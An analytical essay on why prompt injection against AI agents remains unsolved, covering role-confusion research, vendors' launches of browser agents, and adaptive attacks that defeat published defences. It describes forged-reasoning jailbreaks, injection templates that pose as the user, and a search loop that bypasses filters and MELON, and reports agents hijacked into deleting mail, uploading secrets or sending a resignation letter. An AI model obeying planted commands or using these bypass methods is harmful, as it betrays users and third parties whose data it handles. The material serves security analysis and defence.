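| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

Changing the tag lowered the user score by only 3 to 12 points. If the tags determined the score, the middle column would be near zero.

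System prompts had a related weakness, which the researchers tested only on gpt-oss-20b. Untagged text at the very start of the input had a system score near 100%, while a correctly tagged system prompt that began 100 tokens in scored about 5%. The researchers also used the model's system and user scores to predict which instruction it would follow in 160 prompts whose system and user instructions conflicted. These predictions scored 0.74, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.59 for predictions based on prompt length alone.

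### Forged reasoning, with and without the style

If style can outweigh the tag, an attacker should gain by imitating the most trusted role. Models are trained to act on the conclusions of their own reasoning, so the researchers built an attack that adds forged reasoning to a harmful request. The forged text copies the target model's style and concludes that the request is allowed. They tested the attack on six OpenAI models (gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b, o4-mini and three sizes of GPT-5) with 313 harmful requests from a standard benchmark. The bare requests and standard jailbreaks had succeeded 0–4% of the time. The new attack succeeded about 60% of the time on average, with rates from 17% to 52% for the GPT-5 models and above 80% for the others.

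Forgeries worked almost as often when they gave an absurd reason, such as the colour of the user's shirt (60%), as when they gave a plausible one (63%).

The style mattered a great deal. When the researchers had a second model rewrite each forgery to make the same argument without the target model's typical phrasing, success fell from 61% to 10%. The forged text's average reasoning score fell from 79% to 29%, compared with 68% for the model's genuine reasoning. Smaller edits had smaller effects. Replacing a single two-word phrase cut success to 42%, and smoothing out the clipped sentence structure cut it to 26%. The paper attributes the results for these smaller edits to gpt-oss-20b but elsewhere reports a success rate above 80% for that model, so either the label is wrong or the two tests differed in some unexplained way.

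By the definitions used earlier, the fall from 61% to 10% is a result about jailbreaking, because the attacker is the user and no third party's text is involved. The researchers separately tested indirect prompt injection, using an agent that summarised Wikipedia pages containing a hidden command to upload a file of secrets. The command alone succeeded 26% of the time against gpt-oss-20b and 0–2% of the time against every other model. With forged reasoning added, the command succeeded 56–70% of the time.

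### A thousand agent trials

Most real injections imitate the user rather than reasoning. People write in too many ways for anyone to strip out a "user style", so the researchers kept one command fixed, again to upload a file of secrets, and wrote 212 templates that varied the text around it. Some claimed in plain words that the command came from the user, others that it came from a tool. Some copied the tag formats of other companies' models, and some surrounded the command with irrelevant text. In every test, the agent was gpt-oss-20b, and it was asked to summarise one of ten Wikipedia articles that contained the command.

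The researchers measured the user score of the command's tokens before the agent wrote anything, then let the agent run. Over 1,000 trials, the attack success rate rose almost steadily with the score, from 2% in the lowest group to 70% in the highest. Claiming to be the user affected the model's internals as well as its behaviour. Templates that made this claim were 24% of the set, but all of the top 5% by user score.

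The researchers also checked whether the user score only reflected the role claimed in the template. In a regression that controlled for that role, the score still predicted success, and a ten-point rise in the score went with about 1.8 times the odds of a successful attack.

### What the correlation does not prove

The rise from 2% to 70% comes from a single small model. The researchers probed only four models, all with open weights and 20 to 120 billion parameters, and leave larger ones to future work. Their evidence about GPT-5 consists of attack results, since nobody outside OpenAI can examine its internal vectors.

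The correlation also doesn't show that a high user score makes an attack succeed. A template that presents a command as coming from the user might raise the score and, separately, make the command stand out more in a long page. The score would then predict success without causing it. The rewriting experiment is stronger evidence because it changed the text deliberately. It shows that style affects success, but not that style works through the role score. Testing that would require changing the internal vectors directly, keeping the text the same, and seeing whether the model's behaviour changed.

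*Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (Gupta and Tembey, 2026), from the vendor Operant AI, provides a partial check on other models. It adapts the role probe to Qwen3.6 and Gemma 4, using 2,000 attacks on each model and 1,000 harmless inputs. On the same scale, where 0.5 is chance, the probe separated successful attacks from harmless text at 0.82 for Qwen and 0.80 for Gemma, and failed attacks at 0.63 and 0.76. Role scores therefore track success in these models too, although the adapted probe measured likeness to system text instead of user text. A measure of how far the model's attention shifts away from its task did better on successful attacks, at 0.95 and 0.89. Role confusion could cause that shift, or could be a weaker sign of the same thing. Gupta and Tembey call for experiments that intervene on the cause.

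They also cite a study of Qwen3-8B by Jianshuo Dong and colleagues that poses a problem for the role-confusion theory. It covered 634 steps in which the agent had met an injection and a probe had detected it. In 47% of those steps, the model named the risk in its own text and still took an action that did nothing to avoid it. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell attribute the failure to how models perceive text, not to whether they obey the rules about it. Recognizing a risk isn't quite the same as recognizing which role a passage belongs to, but Dong's result suggests that correct perception would not always be enough to prevent the failure.

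### Cannot be guaranteed, or cannot be made safe

Proponents of this explanation sometimes make a weak claim and sometimes a strong one. The weak claim is that nobody can guarantee a current language model will resist prompt injection. The strong claim is that no amount of training can make one safe against it.

Pant and colleagues offer a formal argument for the weak claim. They consider any system that processes trusted and untrusted text through the same vectors and bases its control decisions, such as whether to call a tool, on the result. They ask that these decisions stay the same when the untrusted text changes its wording or encoding but not its meaning. For trusted text s, and untrusted texts u and u′ that mean the same thing,

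control(s, u) = control(s, u′).

One part of the argument concerns telling the two kinds of text apart. If trusted and untrusted passages are equally common, the lowest possible error rate for a judge who has only the vectors is

½(1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, is 1 when the two kinds of text never produce the same vectors and 0 when their vectors follow the same distribution. Any overlap leaves some error. The other part concerns training. Developers can train a model on only finitely many wordings, while a message can have unlimited ones, so correct behaviour on the first set doesn't guarantee correct behaviour on the rest.

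The theorem is narrower than its title. A model that obeyed every planted command in every wording would satisfy the equation, so satisfying it is not the same as resisting prompt injection. The proof also assumes that trusted and untrusted text overlap in a model's later layers. The researchers support this with measurements of Llama 3.1 8B, but two groups of vectors can come out close on their measure without sharing a single point. Finally, the proof concludes that the equation fails, but the argument shows only that training can't ensure it holds. These problems don't undermine the weak claim, which needs little more than the point about training. That point applies to any system that people can check only by trying examples.

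The theorem also does not apply to systems whose structure keeps instructions and data separate, for instance by having ordinary code outside the model decide which tool calls to allow.

If the strong claim is true, attackers who adapt will keep succeeding often whatever the training, and gains against known attacks will vanish when someone invents a new kind. If only the weak claim is true, success rates can fall very low, but new attacks will still get through now and then, and even a measured rate of zero won't let a developer guarantee anything about text nobody has tried. Measured rates can therefore count against the strong claim, but only a proof that a model of the current design resists every attack could refute the weak one.

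David C mostly makes the weak claim. He says once that the risk "can't be mitigated", but most of his article is advice on reducing it. Fogel is also close to the weak claim, since he discusses what defenders must do until models and the software around them can enforce firm separation. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell come closest to the strong claim. They expect defence to remain "perpetual whack-a-mole" unless models achieve genuine role perception. Willison (2026) took their paper as confirmation that it is "not possible" for models to distinguish privileged text from untrusted text. That goes beyond the results, which show that four models don't make this distinction.

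### Falling success rates and memorised attacks

The main objection is that attack success rates have fallen even though models, as far as anyone outside the companies knows, still process instructions and data as one stream. If the missing boundary were what kept rates high, they should not have fallen until models had one. The web version of *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, last updated in June 2026, acknowledges that the leading closed models can now mostly defend against the forged-reasoning attack.

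The researchers reply that models have learned to recognise attacks but still don't register who wrote the text. They say a model can resist a planted command by registering that it sits in a tool's output, which has no authority to give orders. This would work against any wording. A model can also match the command to a kind of attack it met in training, which works until someone finds a new kind. They believe current models rely on this second method. On forged reasoning, they suspect newer models have learned to distrust text that doesn't sound quite like their own thinking. As evidence that models are still vulnerable, they cite a May 2026 study in which automated attacks succeeded 11% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 and 25% of the time against GPT-5.4.

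They add that memorised defences have a drawback. A model that learns to suspect reasoning-like text has to suspect its own reasoning, and one that learns to suspect uploads will hesitate when its real user asks for one. This makes the reply testable. If attack rates fall because developers have made models warier in general, the models should also refuse more legitimate requests. If refusals don't rise, memorised suspicion is a poor explanation of the fall.

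Some of the evidence fits the reply. Claude Mythos 5 was weak in the browser despite strong results in coding, as one would expect if models learn resistance separately for each setting. GPT-5.6 Luna also held up much better against OpenAI's own attacker than against outsiders' attacks. Opus 5 fits less well, because it improved on Opus 4.8 in coding, browsing and computer use. But most of the attacks in those tests came from methods developed on earlier models, so the results don't show how Opus 5 would do against new kinds of attack.

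The reply also omits a third way to resist an injection. In the email example, a model could decline to forward the mail because summarising it doesn't require sending anything. The model would need to keep track of the user's request, which role confusion can disrupt, but it would not need to have seen the attack before. Developers could improve this check through training, without changing the architecture. A low attack success rate alone doesn't show whether a model is using this check or a memorised pattern. The check would help less when the user's task requires the risky action, as when an assistant pays invoices.

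The missing boundary also can't explain why some models that lack it are much more vulnerable than others. In Gray Swan's benchmark, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol ten times as often as against Opus 5. The difference most likely comes from how hard each developer trained its models against attacks.

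## Second explanation: companies shipped agents before a fix existed

A language model that has no boundary between instructions and data does little harm until someone connects it to a mailbox or a browser. Companies released one product after another with such connections in 2025 and 2026, when the weakness had been public for three years. According to the commercial-pressure explanation, they did so because waiting would have cost them more than the attacks did. The best evidence for this is what the companies wrote about prompt injection when they launched these products.

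### OpenAI's Atlas browser

OpenAI launched Atlas, a web browser with ChatGPT built in, on 21 October 2025. In agent mode, ChatGPT reads pages, clicks and types, and users can let it work in their logged-in accounts. In the launch announcement, which Willison quoted, OpenAI conceded that its precautions "don't eliminate every risk" and asked users to monitor the agent. On prompt injection, it mostly referred readers to the system card for an earlier product from July.

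The next day Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, published a longer statement on X. *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas* (Willison, 2025) reproduces most of it with comments. Stuckey called prompt injection "a frontier, unsolved security problem" and expected attackers to spend significant time and resources on it. He wanted users eventually to trust the agent as they would their most competent and security-conscious colleague. For now, he recommended using the agent while logged in only for narrow tasks on very trusted sites. He wrote that asking it to add ingredients to a shopping cart was generally safer than a request like "review my emails and take whatever actions are needed". The email request would also save a busy person more work.

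Two months later, in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), OpenAI went further and said that prompt injection was unlikely ever to be fully solved. It expected to be working on the problem "for years to come", and it acknowledged that agent mode "expands the security threat surface".

The post announced that OpenAI's automated attacker had found a new class of attacks, and that the company had trained a new model against them and sent it to all Atlas users. In its example, the attacker plants an email in the user's inbox. When the user later asks the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent instead sends the user's chief executive a resignation letter. Anyone who used agent mode before the update was therefore running an agent open to attacks that OpenAI had not yet found.

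OpenAI was open about the risk, judged the product worth launching despite it, and asked users to help manage it. The commercial-pressure explanation depends on evidence of this kind of decision.

### Claude for Chrome and Comet

Anthropic released its own browser agent, the Claude for Chrome extension, in stages, starting with a pilot for 1,000 Max plan subscribers who joined through a waiting list. In *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, the company reported that attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without safeguards and 11.2% with them, across 123 test cases covering 29 attack scenarios. In one attack before the new safeguards, an email posing as a message from the user's employer asked for old mail to be deleted for "mailbox hygiene", and Claude deleted it without asking the user. The safeguards cut the success rate from 35.7% to zero for four kinds of attack that only work in browsers, such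 as those using form fields that people cannot see.

Anthropic blocked the pilot version from financial sites and some other categories, and advised testers to keep it away from legal and medical information. It said it had to fix some vulnerabilities before a general release and wanted attack success rates "much closer to zero". When it launched Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it opened the extension to everyone on the Max plan. By then its test attacker succeeded in 1.4% of attempts. The earlier 11.2% came from a test with a different attacker, so the two figures don't measure one continuous improvement. Anthropic's *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use* describes even a 1% rate as a "meaningful risk" and prompt injection as "far from a solved problem".

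Anthropic was more careful than OpenAI in ways that outsiders can check. It started with a small group, published its failure rate at the start, and widened access after the rate had fallen. Both companies still ended 2025 with a browser agent on the market and a public statement that attackers could fool it. Competition was also part of Anthropic's reasoning. It called browser-using AI "inevitable" and said that rival agents were already emerging, which made its safety work "especially urgent". The pilot served both that work and the release.

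Perplexity's Comet is weaker evidence for this explanation. Most of the public evidence about it comes from Brave, which makes a competing browser. In August 2025, Brave showed that a planted comment could take over Comet's agent. Around the time of the Atlas launch, it published research that, according to Fortune, found the same weakness in AI browsers generally. This evidence shows how Comet failed and how Perplexity patched it, but not what Perplexity knew when it released the browser.

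### What a vendor gains and loses by launching

The incentive argument begins with buyers, who can't tell how secure an agent is. A hijacked assistant can still return a normal summary. Companies are not much better placed than individuals, because most see little of the model's reasoning and few can afford automated attack testing, as VentureBeat points out. A vendor that makes its agent twice as hard to fool therefore struggles to charge more for it. Economists call this a market for lemons, after bad used cars. If buyers can't tell good cars from bad ones, they pay the price of an average car, and sellers have little reason to offer a better one. Developers' published attack rates could help buyers compare agents, but the earlier comparison showed that developers measure those rates in different ways.

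Part of the harm also falls on people who never chose the product. A mailbox contains other people's messages, so a command that forwards recent mail exposes the senders as well as the user. In the Cline case, the altered release reached programmers who had only installed a coding tool. The vendor faces consequences for such harm if the victims trace the leak and then sue, complain publicly or leave.

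Delay, by contrast, hurts the vendor directly. An assistant that already has a user's accounts and preferences is a nuisance to replace, so the company that signs the user up first has an advantage. Gene Munster of Deepwater Asset Management put the number of people using personal agents at about 20 million in November 2026 and expected a billion within a few years, according to Asianet Newsable's *Apple Bringing Agent Capabilities To Siri*. Munster invests in technology companies, but his forecast shows what vendors think they could miss.

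A simple inequality puts these points together. Let G be the profit a vendor gives up by waiting, H the total harm it expects from attacks in that time, and s the share of H that comes back to the vendor. The vendor does better by launching when

G > s · H.

Suppose a vendor that waited a year would lose 100,000 subscribers who each pay $20 a month, so G is $24 million. Suppose also that the agent has a million users and that injections cost one in a hundred of them $5,000 each during the year, so H is $50 million. If the vendor bears a twentieth of that harm, it loses $2.5 million by launching and $24 million by waiting, so it launches. It would wait if it had to pay for all the harm.

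These numbers are invented, and the answer depends on them. If injections cost only one user in ten thousand $5,000, H is $500,000, and the vendor would launch even if it had to pay for all the losses. Confirmed losses so far look more like this second case. If so, the vendors made a reasonable decision that a company liable for all the losses would also have made, and the incentive problem hardly mattered. The main reason for doubt is that H will grow as vendors keep giving agents access to more.

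The inequality also assumes that waiting has a benefit. OpenAI expected the problem to last for years, and nobody knew when a fix would come, so a company that refused to launch without one would have left the market. It could still have waited for a lower attack rate, as Anthropic did for a few months.

### Who could change the sums

A vendor's share of the harm, s, depends partly on law and partly on customers. A rule that made vendors pay for what a hijacked agent does would raise s directly. Official advice does much less to raise it. According to Techzine's *OpenAI*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre tells organisations to limit the risk and impact of prompt injection instead of expecting a complete fix. That is sensible advice for organisations, but a vendor loses nothing when a customer ignores it.

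The warnings that come with agents may even lower s, since a user told by the vendor to watch the agent is in a weaker position to complain. Willison objected that logged-in use leaves security decisions to users, which he called an unfair burden for almost anyone. He also questioned Stuckey's comparison with a trusted colleague. Willison would let a friend use his browser because the friend would face social consequences for abusing it, whereas nobody can hold an AI system accountable in that way.

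Large customers could put pressure on vendors, but some evidence suggests that most don't. TechVerda's *OpenAI Confirms Prompt Injection Is Permanent* cites a VentureBeat survey in which 34.7% of technical decision-makers had bought and installed dedicated tools for filtering prompts and detecting abuse, and attributes the low number to indecision. The survey is weak evidence of neglect, because filters are only one defence and David C warned buyers to be suspicious of products that claim to stop prompt injection. Some customers do act. In autumn 2026, Sweden's Government Offices restricted browser access to ChatGPT and Claude on work computers but let some staff use the models on an approved platform, according to Observer's *Apple Software Chief Craig Federighi Opens Siri AI to App Developers* (2026).

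### Normalisation of deviance

The incentive argument assumes that vendors see the risk clearly and accept it. Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, argued in a December 2025 essay that organisations gradually stop seeing the risk. He borrowed the phrase "normalization of deviance" from Diane Vaughan, a sociologist who studied the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in the shuttle's boosters on earlier flights, but each safe landing made the damage look more acceptable to the people in charge, until a seal failed.

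Rehberger, quoted in Willison (2025), argues that companies let a model's output trigger real actions even though the model does not reliably follow instructions, especially when an attacker is involved. This usually goes well, so they lower their guard or drop human checks because "it worked last time", and they come to "confuse the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security".

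The statistics support the warning, since a clean record is compatible with a true rate above zero, as in the earlier browser tests. Even if 1,000 sessions without an incident were a fair sample, the rate could still be 0.3%, or 3,000 successful attacks in a million sessions. Prompt injection is also worse than faulty seals because the seals failed according to temperature and chance, while attackers can wait until an agent holds something worth stealing. The early sessions may therefore not be a fair sample.

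Rehberger's argument lacks direct evidence of the change inside companies. Evidence that a vendor had normalised the risk would show it requiring approval for an action, then removing the requirement because some time had passed without trouble. The public statements are evidence against it, since OpenAI and Anthropic kept telling customers that the problem was unsolved. But a company can repeat a warning while its engineers and customers stop acting on it. Normalisation may better describe the customers, who click through approvals and connect one more account because nothing bad has happened so far.

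A vendor that has calculated the risk and accepted it will change its behavior when the risk becomes more expensive, for instance when it has to pay compensation. But if a vendor has stopped noticing the risk, seeing its own agent fail a test might be enough to change its behavior, without any new penalty.

### The effort vendors put into defence

Vendors put substantial work into the problem, which they would have had little reason to do if they gained so much from ignoring it. OpenAI trained language models to attack its browser agent using reinforcement learning, in which a model learns to repeat whatever earns it a reward. The attacking model can send a draft attack to a simulator, which shows how the browser agent would respond, including the reasoning that OpenAI withholds from the public. The attacker then revises the draft and tries again. The attacks it found could steer the agent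 through dozens or hundreds of steps.

Anthropic says it rewarded Claude during training for recognising and refusing commands planted in simulated web pages. It also improved its filters and employed people to look for attacks, because people were better than automated systems at finding creative ones.

This effort is consistent with the incentive argument, which predicts too little spending rather than none. Vendors bear some of the harm, and an embarrassing public attack could cost them customers. They also need agents that work, and an agent that resigns on a user's behalf is not working. But the effort rules out the claim that companies simply neglected the problem. It is harder to say how much they should have spent. OpenAI describes its attacker in detail but doesn't give its cost, so outsiders can't compare spending on defence with spending on new features.

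Vendors also argue that launching helps them find a fix. Anthropic said that internal testing can't reproduce the variety of real browsing, and it planned to use attacks from the pilot to improve its classifiers and models. Willison, a sceptic about browser agents, agreed that OpenAI had an advantage because it could watch its whole user base for new attacks and respond quickly. This is a good argument for a pilot with 1,000 people but a weaker one for a general release, where ordinary customers are the first to face a new attack.

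### Apple's slower Siri

Apple, a rich company that delayed its agent, looks like a counterexample. In March 2025 it said that a more personal Siri, able to look up information in a user's apps and act on it, would take longer than planned. Willison (2025) had "a hunch that this delay might relate to security", because the new Siri would combine private data, tools and messages from strangers.

Apple gave a different reason. Its software chief, Craig Federighi, said in June 2025 that the first version's architecture could not reach the quality customers expected (Tom's Guide, *Apple WWDC Interview*). Digitimes, summarising his interviews with several outlets, also describes a problem of user experience and reliability. Reliability could include resistance to attack, but Federighi did not say so. The 2025 delay is therefore poor evidence that any company held back an agent because of prompt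 injection.

Apple's later choices are better evidence. In *Secure your app*, a talk at Apple's 2026 developer conference, an engineer said that "solving indirect prompt injection is an active research area". He told developers to start with protections that always behave the same way, such as asking the user to confirm risky actions, because their guarantees are easier to check. Apple had used some of the protections from the talk in its new assistant, Siri AI, whose English beta began in September 2026.

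Siri AI can read the screen, mail and messages, but it acts when the user asks. Rival agents from OpenAI, Meta and xAI can pursue a goal over a long period and decide for themselves when to pause or resume. On 2 November John Ternus, Apple's chief executive since September, described Siri as "primarily request-based". He wants Siri to have agent features, but not until Apple can be sure that users understand the risks, according to AppleInsider's *Siri AI will not get real chatbots until Apple can secure them* (2026). Waiting for a request protects users only partially, because the user in the earlier email example also made a simple request, and the stranger's command arrived with the answer.

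In private, Ternus has reportedly been less patient. He reproached Federighi for lacking the urgency of OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, according to Clubic's *Course à l'IA*, which cites Bloomberg. Federighi has a reputation as a sceptic who worries about AI's effects on privacy, security and jobs. According to Asianet Newsable, Bloomberg's reporter expected Siri to become more like an agent as early as 2027 and doubted that Apple had much choice, given consumer and market demand.

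Apple felt the pressure to ship agents even though it could have waited. With $114.5 billion of revenue in a single quarter, it depends much less on agents than OpenAI does, and it launched later and with narrower powers, which fits the incentive argument. But Apple was also behind its rivals in AI and had turned to Google for help with its models, so some of its apparent caution may have been inability. At the 2026 conference, Apple presented a feature that would let Siri replace weak passwords on one site after another without asking the user each time. The feature disappeared from the beta that summer, and Clubic gives no reason, so it is hard to tell whether Apple removed it out of caution or because it couldn't make it work.

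### Users who wanted the access

Vendors can also say that they gave people what they asked for. Anthropic argues that an agent has to be able to act on a user's behalf to be useful, and many customers evidently agree, since more than a third of consumers in Menlo's 2026 survey had given an agent access to their email. But vendors hear mainly from people who worry less about access, because those who worry most tend to stay away. In Menlo's research, 76% of American adults who don't use AI cited privacy concerns, though Observer, which reported the figure, cautions that Menlo is an investor in Anthropic.

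Popular demand is consistent with the commercial-pressure explanation, because much of the pressure comes from demand. Vendors deserve less blame when users knowingly accept the risk of an attack, but most users had no way to know how likely an attack was.

Some of the demand for agents would also have been met without any large company. Justin Alvey built his mail-reading phone assistant as a prototype in 2023, and OpenClaw, which can read mail and run commands, is open-source software. Enthusiasts gave models access to their own accounts because it was useful and fun. Commercial vendors brought such assistants to people who would never have installed one themselves.

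### Did pressure prevent a fix, or spread the exposure?

The commercial-pressure explanation can mean either that companies left a fixable flaw unfixed because fixing it wasn't profitable, or that they exposed far more people to a flaw nobody could fix. The launches above support the second meaning much better.

If commercial pressure had prevented a fix, we would expect to find a remedy, or a promising route to one, that companies passed over. No one has found a remedy that guarantees protection against every attack, including academic researchers and the National Cyber Security Centre, who do not sell browsers. Apple, which moved more slowly, also calls prompt injection an unsolved research problem. Companies may have neglected a different kind of model because the current kind was selling well, but that is a guess, since nobody did the research.

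The claim is more plausible if a fix means a tolerable attack rate. In Claude for Chrome, better safeguards stopped most of the attacks that had been succeeding, with no change to the underlying Sonnet 4 model. Developers might have had such safeguards earlier if they had started work on them earlier. But Anthropic improved its safeguards while running the pilot, and may have needed what it learned there.

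The evidence that competitive pressure spread exposure to prompt injection is more direct. OpenAI acknowledged that agent mode enlarged the attack surface but launched it anyway. Anthropic referred to rival products when explaining its move into browsers. Apple's chief executive reportedly wanted the company to catch up. None of these decisions caused the flaw, and all of them would make sense even if it were impossible to fix.

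The two meanings lead to different predictions about what would happen if courts started making vendors pay for the damage hijacked agents do, or if one attack caused a loss too large to ignore. If pressure mainly spreads exposure, vendors will remove permissions and add confirmations within weeks, but attacks will fool the underlying models almost as often as before. Vendors can withdraw features quickly. Observer reports that Meta suspended sharing in its Muse agent after researchers found that shared links could reveal sensitive information, although that flaw was not prompt injection. If pressure kept the models themselves weak, there should be a sustained fall in the rate at which attacks succeed, including attacks the developers had never seen.

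## Third explanation: defences were tested against fixed attacks

Until 2025, most people who proposed a defence against prompt injection tested it by running a list of known injections against the defended model and reporting how many worked. This was easier than inventing new attacks and trying them, but it couldn't show whether the model would resist attacks that weren't on the list. According to the weak-testing explanation, these tests made ineffective defences look successful, so researchers kept building on those defences and buyers trusted them.

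The main evidence is *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025), a paper by researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, ETH Zürich and elsewhere. The researchers tested twelve defences, ten against prompt injection and two against jailbreaks, using attacks that adapt to each one. The original tests had put the attack success rate near zero for most of the defences. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

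### The attack loop

A static attack is finished once someone has written it. An adaptive attacker repeats four steps:

1. Propose: write some candidate injections.
2. Score: run each candidate against the defended system and rate how close it came to the goal.
3. Select: keep the most promising candidates.
4. Update: use the results to write the next candidates differently.

Nasr and colleagues ran this loop in four forms. In the gradient form, the attacker uses the model's weights to calculate which wording changes would make the wanted output more likely. Outsiders can't do this to a closed model, and the researchers found the method unreliable even with access to the weights, because small wording changes can shift a model's behaviour unpredictably. They used it on only one defence, which was designed to stop jailbreaks.

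In the reinforcement learning form, the attacker is itself a language model. It gets five tries in a session and sees the target's reply and a score after each one. Training then adjusts the attacker towards whatever scored well. In one test, though, the attacker learned to repeat the target phrase many times, which raised its score but revealed nothing about the defence. The researchers therefore checked the successful attacks by hand.

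The search-based attack keeps a pool of past attempts and asks a strong language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to improve on some of them, eight candidates at a time. Another model grades each result from 1 to 10, because a plain yes or no would not show whether the attempts were improving. The attacker could query the defended system up to 800 times in each scenario.

In the human version of the attack, people do all four steps. The researchers held an online contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Each contestant typed an injection, watched the agent's reasoning and tool calls, and tried again.

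### AgentDojo and the broken defences

Most of these tests ran on AgentDojo, a benchmark that Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2024. It simulates an assistant with tools for office work, Slack, travel and banking. Each test case pairs a user's request with an attacker's goal and puts the attacker's text in something the assistant has to read. For example, the user might ask who is invited to an event whose calendar entry contains a command to email a stranger. The benchmark automatically checks whether the assistant did what the user wanted and whether it did what the attacker wanted. AgentDojo comes with only static attacks, which defences soon beat, according to Nasr and colleagues.

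The table gives their results for eight defences. MetaSecAlign's developers reported its 2% figure. Nasr and colleagues measured the rest, using Gemini 2.5 Pro for the four filters and Llama 3.3 70B for MELON.

| Defence | What it does | Static attacks | Adaptive search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks trusted text with special delimiters | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
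| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model to ignore planted commands | 2% | 96% |
| Protect AI | Filters incoming text | 15% | 90% |
| PromptGuard | Filters incoming text | 26% | 94% |
| Model Armor | Filters incoming text (Google's product) | 28% | 90% |
| PIGuard | Filters incoming text | 0% | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the model twice and compares its tool calls | 23% | 76%, or 95% with full knowledge of the defence |

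The successful attacks help explain the gap. Prompt Sandwiching reminds the model of the user's request, but the search found injections that presented the attacker's task as a step the request required, so the reminder did nothing to stop them. Filters look for text that reads like an order to the model, but the search found injections that read like routine office notes. MELON does a second run with the user's request replaced by a request for a summary, and raises an alarm if both runs make the same tool call. An attacker who knew this could word a command so that it applied only in the first run.

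The remaining two defences against prompt injection did no better. StruQ trains a model to ignore commands in a separate data section, but Nasr and colleagues got the model to print a phrase of their choosing in every case they tried. Data Sentinel checks whether text stops a model from repeating a secret key. The attacker found text that passed this check and still switched the model to a different task, which it did about as well as it would have without the defence.

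The researchers left out designs that fix an agent's plan before it reads any untrusted text, because the design itself would make attacks fail in most of their scenarios. Their result therefore applies to defences that depend on a model recognising or resisting malicious text.

### What the 1% for Spotlighting measured

The detailed results behind the rise from 1% to above 95% depend on the model that the defence protects, so they don't simply show one defence collapsing.

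| Base model | No defence, static | No defence, search | Spotlighting, static | Spotlighting, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 100% | 28% | 99% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 35% | 100% | 28% | 99% |
| MetaSecAlign 70B | 5% | 96% | 1% | 99% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 75% | 0% | 47% |

The 1% matches the result for Spotlighting on MetaSecAlign, a model its developers had already trained against injections. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, Spotlighting barely lowered the rate even for static attacks. A reader could therefore easily think the delimiters caused a reduction that came from the training.

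The GPT-5 Mini results are the clearest evidence for the weak-testing explanation. Static attacks never succeeded against the undefended model, which made it look safe without a defence, but the search broke it in 75% of scenarios.

The same results show that some defences helped. Spotlighting cut the search attack's success rate against GPT-5 Mini from 75% to 47%, and PIGuard cut it to 49%. Nasr and colleagues believe that a larger budget would defeat GPT-5 Mini too, which is plausible but untested. But PIGuard also reduced the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini 2.5 Pro completed from 74% to 39%.

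### Five hundred people against one algorithm

The contest and the search attack had 29 scenarios in common. The search succeeded in 69% of them, while the contestants collectively succeeded in all 29.

The contestants beat the search as a group, but that doesn't show that a typical person would. Only three contestants tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search. The group did better largely because many people tried different things, while the search ran only once per scenario. A search with several fresh starts would probably have scored higher.

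Most individual submissions failed. When contestants attacked Gemini 2.5 Pro in its thinking mode, 11.1% of submissions worked without a defence and 0.4% worked with MELON. Against Gemini 2.5 Flash, however, 9.3% worked without PromptGuard and 23.8% worked with it. A filter is unlikely to make attacks easier, so differences in who took part and how hard they tried probably explain much of that increase.

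### How much an attacker would need

When the search succeeded, it usually did so early, which weakens the common objection to these results that real attackers have smaller budgets. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro with Spotlighting, the median number of queries before the first success was 14. Across all combinations of model and defence, the median ranged from 13 to 110, and most searches made little progress after 100 or 200 queries.

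The difference in feedback is more serious. The search used the agent's output after each try and, for filters, the detector's confidence score. A stranger who emails a company's assistant sees neither. The stranger could still get around this by buying the same product, practising on it and sending only the injection that worked, as long as the company's version behaves like the practice copy.

Nasr and colleagues follow the computer security convention of assuming that the attacker knows how the system works and has ample computing power. They test whether a defence works under those conditions, not how much effort it takes to break. That suits the strictest meaning of "solved", a guarantee. A company that only needs a tolerable rate of successful attacks also has to know how much effort an attack takes, and their figures don't include that. The success rates aren't comparable across defences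 either, because the researchers used each defence's own benchmark and chose the attack they thought most likely to beat it. Against StruQ, an attack succeeded if it made the model print a set phrase, which achieves much less than sending someone's files to a stranger.

An earlier study reached a similar result with a different kind of attack. In March 2025, Zhan, Fang and colleagues said in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* that nobody had yet tested defences against indirect injection with adaptive attacks. They used 100 test cases to try eight defences on an agent built on Vicuna-7B and six of the same defences on one built on Llama 3.1 8B. Every defence let through more than 50% of the adaptive attacks. One filter flagged 61% of the original injections on each agent, but after the attacker optimised the text against that filter,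 it flagged only 1% on the Vicuna agent and 10% on the Llama agent.

This attacker had full access to the weights of both the models and the filters, and the models were small. The comparison also exaggerates how badly the defences failed. Ordinary injections succeeded only 9% of the time against the undefended Llama agent, so a rise to over 50% with a defence in place mostly reflects a stronger attacker. The study still shows that the low attack success rates published for these defences were a poor guide to what a determined attacker could do.

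### Did testing change after October 2025?

By late 2026 the criticism was well known. USENIX Security, one of the main security research conferences, accepted *The Attacker Moves Second* in 2026. Researchers published new attack tools, and *AutoDojo* (2026) introduced a generative benchmark for testing defences. Small projects also began testing their own defences. In *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026), the independent researcher Munirathinam reports tests of his own open-source filter, in which one detector caught 19 of 20 attacks before an attacker adapted to it and none of 20 afterwards. In a separate test, a second detector went from catching every attack to catching none after an attacker adapted to it. The complete filter still caught all 20 attacks in that test, but the attacker had targeted only that detector.

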